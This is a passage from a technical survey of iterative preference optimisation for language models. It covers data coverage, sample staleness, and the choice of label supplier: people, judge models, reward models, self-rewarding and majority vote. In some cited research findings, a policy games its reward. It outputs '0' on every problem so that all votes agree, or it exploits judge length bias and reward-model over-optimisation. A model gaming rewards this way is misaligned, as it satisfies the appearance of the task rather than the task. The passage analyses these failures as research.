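A policy closer to the target covers it better, so its next batch of labels is more informative and brings it closer still. If the initial distance is at most $R$ and the batch size $n$ exceeds roughly $C(R)$, the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor of about $R/\sqrt{n}$. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, on-policy DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$ labels in total, while offline DPO needs at least about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. Poor coverage by the starting policy still increases the number of labels on-policy DPO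 needs, but $C(R)$ is multiplied by $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

We can use the one-round formula to see how best to divide a budget of 1,600 labels. The table sets all the constants to 1, starts from a distance of 3, and uses the worst case $C(r) = e^{2r}$.

| Rounds | Labels per round | Error bound at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.053 |
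| 8 | 200 | 0.076 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.112 |
| 40 | 40 | No guaranteed progress |

A single offline batch would need about 144,000 labels to match the four-round result. With 40 labels a round, neither the first batch nor the later ones contain enough information about the target to guarantee any improvement. Between these extremes, adding rounds eventually worsens the result because each fit uses only the newest batch. Kim and colleagues suggest larger batches early in training, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters. The omitted constants can be very large, so the table illustrates the trade-off but is not a guide to batch sizes for real models.

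Kim and colleagues tested the idea on summarisation with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The on-policy version trained for five rounds on fresh pairs, while the off-policy version made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version did much better. The off-policy version levelled off early and declined after its first pass.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Before training, the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' bias towards long answers, was 32.0 per cent. On-policy DPO raised it to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 per cent over three rounds, compared with 41.3 per cent after three passes of off-policy training. The final gap between the two methods was 4.2 points, or 2.4 without the length correction. The benchmark has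 805 prompts, so each score has a sampling error of up to 1.8 points, and the gap alone is only moderate evidence that on-policy training works better.

### Is coverage the real reason?

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They simulated human raters with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which relabelled the pairs in four public datasets. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these pairs using the IPO loss. The online runs used the same loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. A smaller preference model trained on the same relabelled datasets labelled the fresh pairs, so the online runs received no extra information from the simulated raters.

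They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because both methods get worse if they optimise an imperfect signal for too long. The offline runs covered many combinations of learning rate, penalty and training length, while the online runs used one fixed setting. Even so, online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The advantage was largest for summarisation and helpfulness.

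Next they saved every pair that an online run had generated and trained a new policy on those pairs offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling them leaves the coverage unchanged, but on most tasks the resulting policy was hardly better than one trained on ordinary offline data. The exception was a dataset of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. On that dataset, training on the shuffled pairs came close to online training.

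The dataset's overall coverage therefore does not fully explain the advantage. The policy also has to train on each pair at a time when it is likely to give similar responses. This does not follow from the coverage theorems, which describe policies that fit the data well, because the order of the data does not change which policy fits best. A plausible explanation is that training stops before reaching the best-fitting policy, or that a small model cannot fit pairs from so many stages at once.

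Two further results by Tang and colleagues suggest that coverage matters more in other settings. When they replaced the IPO loss with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and ordinary offline data narrowed more slowly.

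The benefit of fresh samples also depends on how likely the reference policy is to produce good responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on small choice problems, synthetic language tasks and full-scale preference datasets. On-policy sampling helped most when the highest-reward responses were unlikely under the reference policy. When the reference policy already produced them often, offline fine-tuning could be sufficient. This difference may be one reason why developers have reported such different experiences with offline data. Losses that explicitly lower the probability of bad responses, as DPO's does and RAFT's does not, gave a further benefit on top of that from fresh samples.

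### How stale the samples can be

Sampling after every update takes a lot of compute, and the evidence suggests it is unnecessary. Tang and colleagues shuffled their saved online pairs to different degrees. Performance stayed constant under mild shuffling and fell sharply only when the order became much more random. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, some versions of DPO with only one refresh every 100 updates still outperformed offline training.

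The number of updates is only a rough guide to when to resample, because samples become stale as the policy changes. With a higher learning rate or a weaker penalty, the policy changes faster, so responses need to be sampled more often. Tajwar and colleagues describe a trade-off between drawing more responses and taking more gradient steps on each one. They found that PPO tolerated reuse better than REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method. PPO limits the influence of responses whose probability has changed a lot since the policy produced them, and the DPO loss has no such mechanism.

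### What to do with old pairs

DAgger keeps all its data, while most preference loops discard each batch after one round. Discarding is wasteful in Kim and colleagues' setting because the hidden reward and the reference policy are fixed, so labels from the first round are still evidence about the same target. Keeping them would lower the error floor.

Old pairs need more care when the target is a win rate against the current policy. As shown in the regret proof, under exact multiplicative-weights updates the total change in a response's log-probability since the first round is $\eta$ times the sum of its win rates, up to a constant. A developer can use this consistently in two ways. The first is to measure changes from the previous policy and use only comparisons with the current policy's responses. The second, which is similar to DAgger's approach, is to measure changes from the first policy,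 keep the comparisons from every round, and multiply the average win rate by $\eta t$. A loop that resets the reference policy to the previous policy but keeps old pairs counts those pairs twice, because the previous policy already reflects them.

The earlier example, in which the supervisor always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, shows the effect. While the policy gave A 80 per cent of the time, C had the highest win rate, 0.85. Once the policy gives C 80 per cent of the time, B has the highest win rate, 0.85, while C has 0.50 and A has 0.15. If half the comparisons still come from the earlier policy, the average win rates are 0.33 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.68 for C, so training keeps pushing towards C.

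DNO mixes in a smaller, decaying share of old pairs. With equal batches, its limits of 30 and 15 per cent would make old pairs up to 31 per cent of the training data. If those pairs all came from the earlier policy in this example, the averages would be 0.26, 0.63 and 0.61, so B would still be narrowly ahead. The problem is much milder under Bradley-Terry preferences, because a response with a higher reward has a higher win rate against any opponent. Old pairs can then distort the size of an update but not the ranking of responses it is based on.

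A developer can also keep old responses and replace their labels. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ENPO. In round $t$, ENPO compares every stored response with $t$ fresh samples from the current policy. This keeps the win rates up to date, but with the batch sizes in the paper's theorem, the first 100 rounds would take about 26 million comparisons.

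### Responses from a stronger model

Tang and colleagues tried to improve a dataset by generating both responses in each pair with a fully trained online policy. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, although the responses were far better than the model's own. Pairs that combined a response from the starting model with one from a partly trained policy worked better than pairs that combined responses from partly and fully trained policies. A large difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself.

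The policy learns little from responses it is very unlikely to produce, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a teacher's response has a log-probability of $-300$ under the policy, while the policy's own responses are around $-100$. If the supervisor prefers the teacher's response 99 per cent of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 46. Even if that whole difference came from raising the teacher's response, its log-probability would only reach $-254$, and the policy would still practically never produce it. Such a pair can help only through what the model generalises from it. Pairing the teacher's response with one of the policy's own, as DNO does, at least lowers the probability of something the policy currently produces.

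The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 nevertheless relied on pairs written by other models. Both models are larger and much more recent than the 770-million-parameter policies in Tang and colleagues' test, so the developers' experience and the test result may both be accurate.

### Choosing pairs to save labels

Eight responses to a prompt form 28 pairs, and a developer may not be able to afford labels for all of them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label provides about the difference in reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the supervisor prefers the first response. A label is therefore about 25 times as informative when the supervisor is equally likely to prefer either response ($p = 0.5$) as when $p = 0.99$.

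Practical recipes usually prefer pairs with a clear winner, as DNO does with its margin filter. Nan and colleagues kept the 70 per cent of candidate pairs with the largest reward margins in their experiments with INPO and XPO. Such pairs suit hard labels better, but the supervisor must score the responses before they can be filtered, so filtering saves training time but not labels.

To choose responses before the supervisor sees them, Kim and colleagues adapt optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that selects measurements to make the most uncertain prediction as accurate as possible. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed before training, that spreads its responses across all the feature directions. After the first round, every direction has some labels, so the policy covers the target well enough for training to finish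 in the second round. The batch size grows roughly in proportion to $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ and no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage.

For language models, this result is so far theoretical. Computing the distribution requires knowing the features in advance and solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses for every prompt.

### Responses the policy never gives

On-policy sampling can improve coverage only where the policy's responses already vary. In the penalised game, a response can be common at equilibrium but too rare under the reference policy to be found by sampling. Suppose one response beats every other with certainty, and the reference policy gives it once in 10 billion samples. If the other responses are all equally good, its win rate against any policy is 0.5 higher than theirs. At the equilibrium with a penalty of $\tau = 0.02$, its odds are $e^{0.5/0.02}$,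 or about 72 billion, times as high as under the reference policy, so the equilibrium policy gives it about 88 per cent of the time. Three rounds with 20,000 prompts and eight responses per prompt produce 480,000 samples, and the reference policy has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of giving this response even once in that many samples.

An exact multiplicative-weights update would raise the probability of a good response that has never been sampled, because it uses the win rates of all responses. The practical loop has no label for such a response, so only generalisation from similar responses could raise its probability.

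Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), a method by Xie and colleagues, changes the loss to make such discoveries more likely. As Nan and colleagues describe it, each round compares one response from the current policy with one response $y'_i$ from the reference policy, and keeps all earlier pairs. The next policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

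The added sum is the bonus term. Minimising it lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy commonly gives, so other responses gain probability, including ones that nobody has judged. The DPO loss rises if a shift contradicts the labels, but probability can still move to an unlabelled response without raising the loss. This made offline DPO fail in Song and colleagues' three-response example. In a loop it is useful, because the supervisor can judge the new response in the next round and correct the policy if the response is bad. Researchers call this strategy optimism in the face of uncertainty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it removes the exponential dependence on the penalty that ordinary online DPO can have.

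The proof for XPO relies on a hidden reward, so it does not extend to cyclic preferences. There the policy also has to hold up against opponents that may give responses it has never met. Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can fail badly in this setting. In their worst-case game, with $n$ samples a round, its policies stay a constant distance from the equilibrium with probability at least $1-\delta$ for as long as

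$$4n(T+1) \;\le\; \delta\, e^{1/(4\tau)}$$

With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this lasts until the algorithm has drawn about 900 million samples. With $\tau = 0.1$ the right side is below 1, so the bound excludes nothing. A stronger penalty makes exploration easier because the equilibrium stays closer to what the reference policy already produces.

ENPO avoids the exponential dependence with two changes to the loop:

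1. When fitting the next policy, it adds a term that rewards high probability on the current policy's own recent samples. This has the opposite sign to XPO's bonus and keeps each step small.
2. It then selects a separate explorer policy and uses that policy's responses in the next round's pairs. The explorer gives responses on which the new policy could still differ most from some alternative policy that the stored pairs have not ruled out.

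Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ times a measure of how hard the game is to explore. A second version reduces the growth to $\log T$ but must solve a full minimax problem in every round. The proof for ENPO assumes a finite set of policies that contains the exact mirror-descent updates, except very close to the equilibrium. Choosing the explorer also requires searching over all policies, which is impossible for a language model.

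Their practical version, DENPO, replaces this search with an approximation that needs less compute. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and repeated each configuration three times. The table gives average length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

| Step size, relative to the default | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
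| 4 | 39.6 | 47.5 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 47.9 |

The starting model scored 28.6 and XPO 40.8. DENPO's best result is about 2 points above INPO's, but INPO scored higher at the default step size. DENPO's clearest advantage is its stability at large step sizes, which the stabilising term alone could explain, without exploration. DENPO also compares each response with four samples from the current policy, so its win rates may be less noisy. The preference labels came from a reward model that gives each response a single score, so the preferences could not form cycles, and the experiment did not test the kind of game for which Nan and colleagues developed the method.

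## Who or what supplies the preference labels

The self-play theorems take the supervisor's preferences as given, so the choice of supervisor determines what the policy learns. Developers use people, language models, trained preference or reward models, the policy itself, or written demonstrations as the supervisor. The table shows what each supervisor has to do when the policy writes five responses to a prompt.

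| Supervisor | What it returns | Work for five responses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A choice or a ranking | 10 comparisons or one ranking | Slow, expensive and inconsistent |
| Judging language model | A choice or a score | 10 comparisons or 5 scores | Sensitive to order and length |
| Pairwise preference model | A probability for each pair | 10 comparisons by a small model | Errors stay fixed unless retrained |
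| Scalar reward model | One number per response | 5 scores | Cannot represent cycles, becomes stale |
| The policy itself | A score or a vote | 5 scores, or a count of matching answers | Reinforces what the policy already believes |
| Demonstrations | The demonstration always wins | None, but each prompt needs a written answer | Improvement stops at the demonstrations |

### Comparisons, scores and sampling error

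Comparing every pair of $K$ responses takes $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, while scoring each response takes $K$ scores. For $K = 5$ that means 10 comparisons or 5 scores, and for $K = 16$ it means 120 comparisons or 16 scores. A round with 20,000 prompts and five responses to each needs 200,000 comparisons or 100,000 scores. Scores put the responses in a single order, so only comparisons can reveal a cycle in the preferences.

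With five samples, each response is compared with only four opponents. If each verdict is just a win or a loss, the estimated win rate is noisy, as SPPO's targets were. For a true win rate of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.23, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 84 opponents.

A supervisor that reports probabilities gives a better estimate of the win rate. Suppose it prefers the response to half of the policy's outputs with probability 0.9, and to the other half with probability 0.5. The win rate is still 0.7, but the only remaining error comes from sampling the opponents, and with four opponents the standard error is 0.1. *S-SPPO* (2026), a variant of SPPO, estimates win rates this way, averaging the probabilities from a small preference model over five samples.

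### People

A person who ranks four responses supplies six preference pairs at once. These pairs contain less information than six separate comparisons, because four responses have only 24 possible rankings, while six comparisons have 64 possible outcomes. The other 40 outcomes all contain a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so a ranking cannot reveal this kind of inconsistency in a single rater's judgements.

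*onPanda* (2026) compares ranking responses with two ways of correcting them. Rewriting a response by hand gave 0.95 pairs per prompt, each containing the original and the edited version. Correcting individual tokens gave 7.43 pairs per prompt, each tied to the position of a correction, and the corrected responses stayed closer to the policy's own style than the hand-edited ones. A corrected token resembles a DAgger label more than a comparison does, because the annotator supplies the right action in a state the policy reached.

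*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats live human feedback as prohibitively expensive and uses a language model to label the preferences instead.

### A language model as judge

In online AI feedback, Guo and colleagues' method, the policy writes two responses to each prompt, a larger model picks the better one, and the policy immediately takes a gradient step on a DPO, IPO or similar loss. The method needs no reward model. Judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the larger model compares each pair in both orders and the developer averages the two results. This doubles the number of calls, so the example round above would need 400,000.

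Human raters compared the online models with offline DPO models trained on existing human preferences. On summarisation, they preferred the online model's response 64 per cent of the time and the offline model's 8 per cent, with the rest tied. The figures were 59 and 20 per cent for helpfulness, and 60 and 4 per cent for harmlessness. The exact summarisation percentages correspond to 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses for the online model, which suggests a sample of only 91 comparisons, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

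The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples, because the two versions also got their preference labels from different sources. The online policy was the smallest model in its family and learned from the judgements of the largest. Part of the gain may therefore come from having a capable and consistent judge.

A judging model is easy to redirect by changing its prompt. When Guo and colleagues added an instruction to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 to about 40, and its responses were still better than the starting model's. A developer using a reward model would have to retrain it to get the same effect. However, a careless prompt can also change what the policy learns.

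*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes binary labels as a bottleneck and asks the judge for a numerical reward instead, but numerical scores can also be coarse. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a common prompt that awards up to five points, the first three for relevance, addressing a substantial part of the question and giving a useful basic answer. Once the policy is good, most responses may score 4 or 5. If half score 4 and half score 5, half of all pairs are tied and provide no preference label.

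### Trained preference and reward models

A pairwise preference model reads two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. PairRM, which SPPO and S-SPPO both use, has only 0.4 billion parameters, so comparing every pair takes little compute. Because the score of a response depends on its opponent, the model can represent cyclic preferences.

In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured how far PairRM's preferences depart from a Bradley-Terry model. On real model outputs, the closest Bradley-Terry fit differed from PairRM's probabilities by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and 1.4 per cent of response triples formed a cycle. Five responses contain ten triples, so at this rate at most about 14 per cent of prompts with five responses would have a cycle. Replacing PairRM with a scalar reward model would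 therefore lose fairly little on most prompts.

In the simplest recipes, developers freeze both kinds of model after fitting them, so both become stale as the policy shifts.

### The policy as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that a frozen reward model cannot improve alongside the policy, and that training the reward model on human labels may limit it to human performance. They prompted Llama 2 70B to score its own responses, then trained it on the resulting preference pairs for three rounds of iterative DPO. The model improved at both following instructions and judging responses.

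Self-rewarding depends on how well the model can judge to begin with. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of it on mathematics, using two models that wrote new problems and scored their own solutions. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 47.6 per cent correct to 42.4, 38.3 and 32.7 over three rounds. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 74.2 per cent and ended at 71.6. The scores the Llama model gave its own solutions agreed poorly with the correct answers, while the Qwen model's agreed better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that self-rewarding methods work poorly on mathematics, and proposes judging individual steps of a solution instead.

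A policy trained with DPO can also supply labels without being prompted to judge responses, because its log-ratio to the reference policy, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as a reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this implicit reward in a method called DICE. In each round, the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and those with the highest and lowest implicit reward form a pair for iterative DPO.

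Suppose each round fitted this reward exactly, with the same $\beta$. The next policy would then satisfy

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \log \frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{t-1}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

so each round would repeat the previous change. The loop receives no new information about anyone's preferences. It can still help if the policy has learned to recognise good responses better than it produces them, because the new pairs apply that knowledge to its current responses.

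This seems to be what happened in the DICE experiments. Two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 12.7 to 20.7 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 18.2 to 27.6 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model. When the same models judged their own responses through a prompt, they reached 14.1 and 21.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the prompt's scores were too coarse to distinguish good responses from one another.

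They also compared labels with GPT-4o's choices on 500 pairs of the policy's responses. Labels from the implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choices 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent for a scalar reward model trained on the same data and 65.6 per cent for one trained on 555,000 comparisons. Each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so only the implicit reward's lead over the model trained on the same data is reasonably clear.

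*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme form of self-judging, in which the reward is the log-probability of the response under the current policy. If the loss sets the log-ratio gap equal to the difference in reward, each exact update squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. A policy that gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent would, over three updates, give the first 69, 84 and then 96 per cent of the time, whether or not that answer is right.

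### Majority vote

For questions with a short final answer, the policy can label its own solutions by majority vote. SeRL samples several solutions to a problem, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the solutions that reach it. Once the solutions are generated, counting matching answers takes almost no compute.

Voting helps when the policy gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong answer. If there are only two possible answers and the policy is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 15 independent samples is right 79 per cent of the time. If the policy is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 21 per cent of the time, and training makes the policy worse.

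With these labels, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 47.6 to 52.6 per cent on MATH-500 over three rounds. Fang and colleagues used reinforcement learning in these runs and DPO in the self-scoring runs, so the labels are not the only difference. A more direct comparison used reinforcement learning on the same problems with either voted or true answers. The Llama model reached 49.8 per cent with voted answers and 49.7 with true ones, so voted answers worked as well as true ones on problems of suitable difficulty.

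When problems that were too hard or too easy were no longer filtered out, however, accuracy on MATH-500 fell sharply after about 100 steps and ended at 11.6 per cent, even though agreement, and therefore reward, kept rising during training. The model often reasoned correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. If every sample's final answer is 0, they all agree with the majority and earn the full reward.

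The filter keeps only problems where the most common answer's share of the votes falls within a chosen range. This removes many unreliable votes, but a mistake the model makes repeatedly can still pass. Voting also does not work for essays or proofs, which have no final answer to count.

### Demonstrations as permanent winners

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no judge because it always counts a demonstration as preferred to the previous policy's response. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model already trained on the demonstrations, so the only new data to generate in each round are the policy's answers.

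To see why SPIN cannot improve a policy that already matches its demonstrations, take any two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt. For such a policy, the pair is as likely to occur with $y$ as the demonstration as with $y'$. For a log-ratio gap $g$, the average loss over the two orders is

$$-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(\beta g) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\beta g)$$

which is lowest at $g = 0$. The best next policy is therefore the current one. The labels carry no information at this point, since no feature of a response predicts whether it will win.

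Suppose the demonstrations contain a good kind of answer 60 per cent of the time and a poor kind 40 per cent. SPIN leads to a policy with the same mixture. Now suppose a supervisor compares the policy's own responses and prefers the good kind to the poor kind 90 per cent of the time. The good kind's win rate against the policy is then 0.4 higher than the poor kind's, whatever the mixture, so with $\eta = 1$ each multiplicative-weights update multiplies the odds of a good answer by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. Five updates raise the share of good answers from the demonstrations' 60 per cent to 92 per cent.

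SPIN can make a policy worse if the policy already writes better answers than the demonstrations, because the loss treats those answers as rejected. It is most useful while the policy's answers are still worse than the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues report that further supervised fine-tuning on the same data stopped helping or made the model worse, while SPIN raised its average score on standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2.

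### How repetition amplifies a judge's errors

A supervisor can make both random and systematic errors. Random errors largely cancel out over many labels, but systematic errors recur in similar cases and build up from round to round.

Suppose padded answers make up 1 per cent of the policy's responses. People prefer them to ordinary answers 45 per cent of the time, but the judge prefers them 55 per cent of the time. Their win rate under the judge is therefore 0.05 higher than that of ordinary answers. With $\eta = 10$, each exact update multiplies their odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. They make up 4 per cent of responses after three rounds, 60 per cent after ten and more than 99 per cent after twenty. If people had supplied the labels, padded answers would have almost disappeared by then.

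Fresh labels from the same judge don't correct its preference for padding, because in a thousand more comparisons it would still prefer padding about 55 per cent of the time. DAgger's new labels correct the learner because the expert is right about the states the learner drifts into. In the preference loop, the policy drifts towards responses that the judge overrates, so the judge's new labels are wrong for those responses. Using the same judge to choose a checkpoint, as S-SPPO does at the end of every round, can't reveal the problem either.

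Something like this may have happened in SPPO's experiments. With PairRM as the judge, each round's policy beat the previous one, whether it was trained with DPO, IPO or SPPO, but scores on general-ability benchmarks began to decline after the first or second round for all three methods. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences, at least as PairRM simulates them, may not improve general ability and can even harm it. That would produce the same pattern even if the labels contained no errors.

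Self-preference, where a model favours text that resembles its own, matters most when the candidate responses come from different models. If the policy judges only its own responses, a constant bonus for its own style cancels out because every response receives it. In DNO, GPT-4-Turbo scores one of its own responses alongside five from the policy, so any self-preference would help its response win and push the policy towards GPT-4-Turbo's style. The same bias can inflate the policy's benchmark score if the teacher also judges the benchmark.

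### Growing length

The most familiar systematic error in preference labels is a bias towards longer responses. In the DICE paper, Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to human raters who favoured longer answers in the original data. In the first round of DICE, the responses with the highest implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest. If the policy learns from such pairs, its responses get longer, and the next round again selects the longest of them.

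DICE subtracts a penalty for each character from the reward, and sets the size of the penalty to make preferred and rejected responses as similar in length as possible. This reduced the average difference from 1,031 to 21 characters. Chen and colleagues also tried mixing in pairs from the dataset used to train the starting model, to protect against errors in the implicit reward. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round. Before that round, the model had a raw win rate of 10.7 per cent and a length-controlled win rate of 12.7 per cent.

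| Original pairs in the mix | Length penalty | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2,570 | 15.4 | 13.3 |
| None | Matched | 2,109 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| None | Twice as strong | 876 | 9.1 | 14.4 |
| Half | None | 2,600 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| Half | Matched | 1,848 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| Half | Twice as strong | 1,185 | 10.8 | 14.9 |

Without a penalty or original pairs, the raw win rate rose by almost 5 points, but the length-controlled rate hardly changed, so most of the apparent gain came from longer answers. The matched penalty fixed this. Doubling the penalty made answers too short and hurt more than it helped. Adding original pairs helped much more without the length penalty than with it, at least in the first round.

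A length penalty works because the developer knows about the bias and can measure it. It does not correct errors that nobody has noticed, which require better labels or a policy that relies less on the labels.

### Refreshed reward models

One way to get better labels is to retrain the supervisor on new human judgements each round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this in a simulation where a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. In each of four rounds, this model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. These labels trained a smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, which was then used to train a 410-million-parameter policy through PPO. Comparing the two reward models' scores could then reveal over-optimisation, where the small model's score rises but true quality does not.

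Over-optimisation shrank with each round as the small reward model came closer to the large one. But in most versions the gains faded after three rounds, and every version still showed some over-optimisation after four. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest labels or a sample of constant size. This is DAgger's aggregation step, which is sound here because the large model's judgements do not change between rounds.

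The starting policy for each round also mattered. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. Iterative DPO and similar methods normally continue from the previous policy, so they may have the same weakness. Rosset and colleagues likewise had to restart DNO after a faulty round.

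### Robust supervisors

Ahmed and colleagues make the policy robust to errors in the labels by training it against an adversary that chooses both the opposing policy and the preference function. The policy maximises its worst-case payoff over all opposing policies and all preference functions within a total KL divergence $\rho$ of the estimated one. Lowering a preference probability from 0.53 to 0.5 adds only 0.0018 to this divergence, while lowering one from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 0.22. The policy therefore learns not to depend on narrow majorities, which may be due to noise.

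This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they solve an approximation. They prove that the average policy approaches the best worst case at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from an error term. Unless a further condition holds, the bound on this term is at least $\rho/(4\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the KL penalty from the regularised game. The values they use in a test game, $\rho = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.05$, make this lower limit 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a win rate.

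In experiments on 60 small games with cyclic preferences, the robust policy had a better worst case than the policy from ordinary Nash training whenever the training budget matched the test budget. Training with too large a budget did harm, and a policy trained with a budget of $\rho = 0.4$ did worse in all 60 games when the actual change was limited to 0.05.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to summarise forum posts, using PairRM's preferences and two values of $\rho$. Three language models not used in training compared the results with those of Nash-MD on 1,000 prompts. In five of the six comparisons, the judge preferred the robust policy 58 to 73 per cent of the time, and the sixth was roughly a tie, at 49 per cent. The robust method also plays against a separately trained opponent instead of Nash-MD's mixture, which could account for part of the gain.

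The method protects against small errors but not confident ones. If the judge prefers a bad answer 90 per cent of the time when people would prefer it 40 per cent, correcting that single pair uses 0.75 of the budget. A budget large enough to allow for such errors would make the policy cautious about nearly everything.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) applies a similar idea to scalar rewards. Each round adds labels, and the policy then maximises its improvement over the previous policy under the least favourable reward function that still fits all the labels reasonably well. The regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model whose true reward is in the chosen class of reward functions, so it covers uncertainty from having too few labels but not a supervisor whose judgement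 is wrong.

Other robust methods address disagreement between groups of raters. For example, MinMax-DPO, described in Liu and colleagues' survey of DPO, seeks a policy that minimises the largest regret across the groups. This gives some protection to minorities that an ordinary minimax winner can ignore.

### A supervisor weaker than the policy

The policy may eventually write answers that its supervisor can no longer assess properly. The theorems still hold in that case, but they guarantee only an equilibrium of the supervisor's preferences. To draw a conclusion about what people would prefer, we need a bound on the supervisor's errors. If its preference probabilities never differ from people's by more than $\epsilon$, its minimax winner $\pi^\star$ satisfies

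$$P_{\text{people}}(\pi^\star \succ q) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \epsilon$$

for every opponent $q$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, people would prefer the policy to any opponent at least 40 per cent of the time. But the bound on the errors has to hold for every pair that the two policies could produce, including answers beyond the supervisor's ability. Checking the supervisor on the starting policy's responses does not establish this.

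A supervisor with noisy preferences can still train a good policy. Suppose noise makes it prefer the better of any two answers only 55 per cent of the time. The best answer still has the highest win rate, so exact updates lead to the same policy as with a supervisor that is right 90 per cent of the time. They take eight times as many rounds at the same step size, because the margin over one half is 0.05 instead of 0.4. The policy can therefore learn to write better answers than its supervisor can, if judging answers is easier than writing them. A supervisor that consistently prefers the worse answer in some class of cases is dangerous, however accurate it is on average.

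The experiments so far fit both possibilities. PairRM is many times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter policy it supervised in SPPO, and its labels improved that policy before scores on general benchmarks declined. The Llama model lost accuracy from the first round when it scored its own solutions, but improved when the labels came from voting. In these runs, how reliable the labels were on the policy's current responses seems to have mattered more than the size of the supervisor.

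A policy that judges itself might avoid the problem, since its judgement could improve as it trains. Yuan and colleagues' result supports this for three rounds. Chen and colleagues found no continued gains from DICE beyond three rounds, and in Fang and colleagues' runs the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 samples also stopped rising. Each round of voting can at most teach the policy to give in one attempt the answer it already gives most often, so further progress requires the vote to become more accurate.

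## Benchmark results on language models

The main benchmark for DNO, SPPO and INPO was AlpacaEval 2.0, where one language model judges the answers of another. Scores rose by 11 to 27 points over a few rounds of training. However, in some runs the judge had also supervised the training, and in most runs the answers grew longer.

### How AlpacaEval 2.0 scores a model

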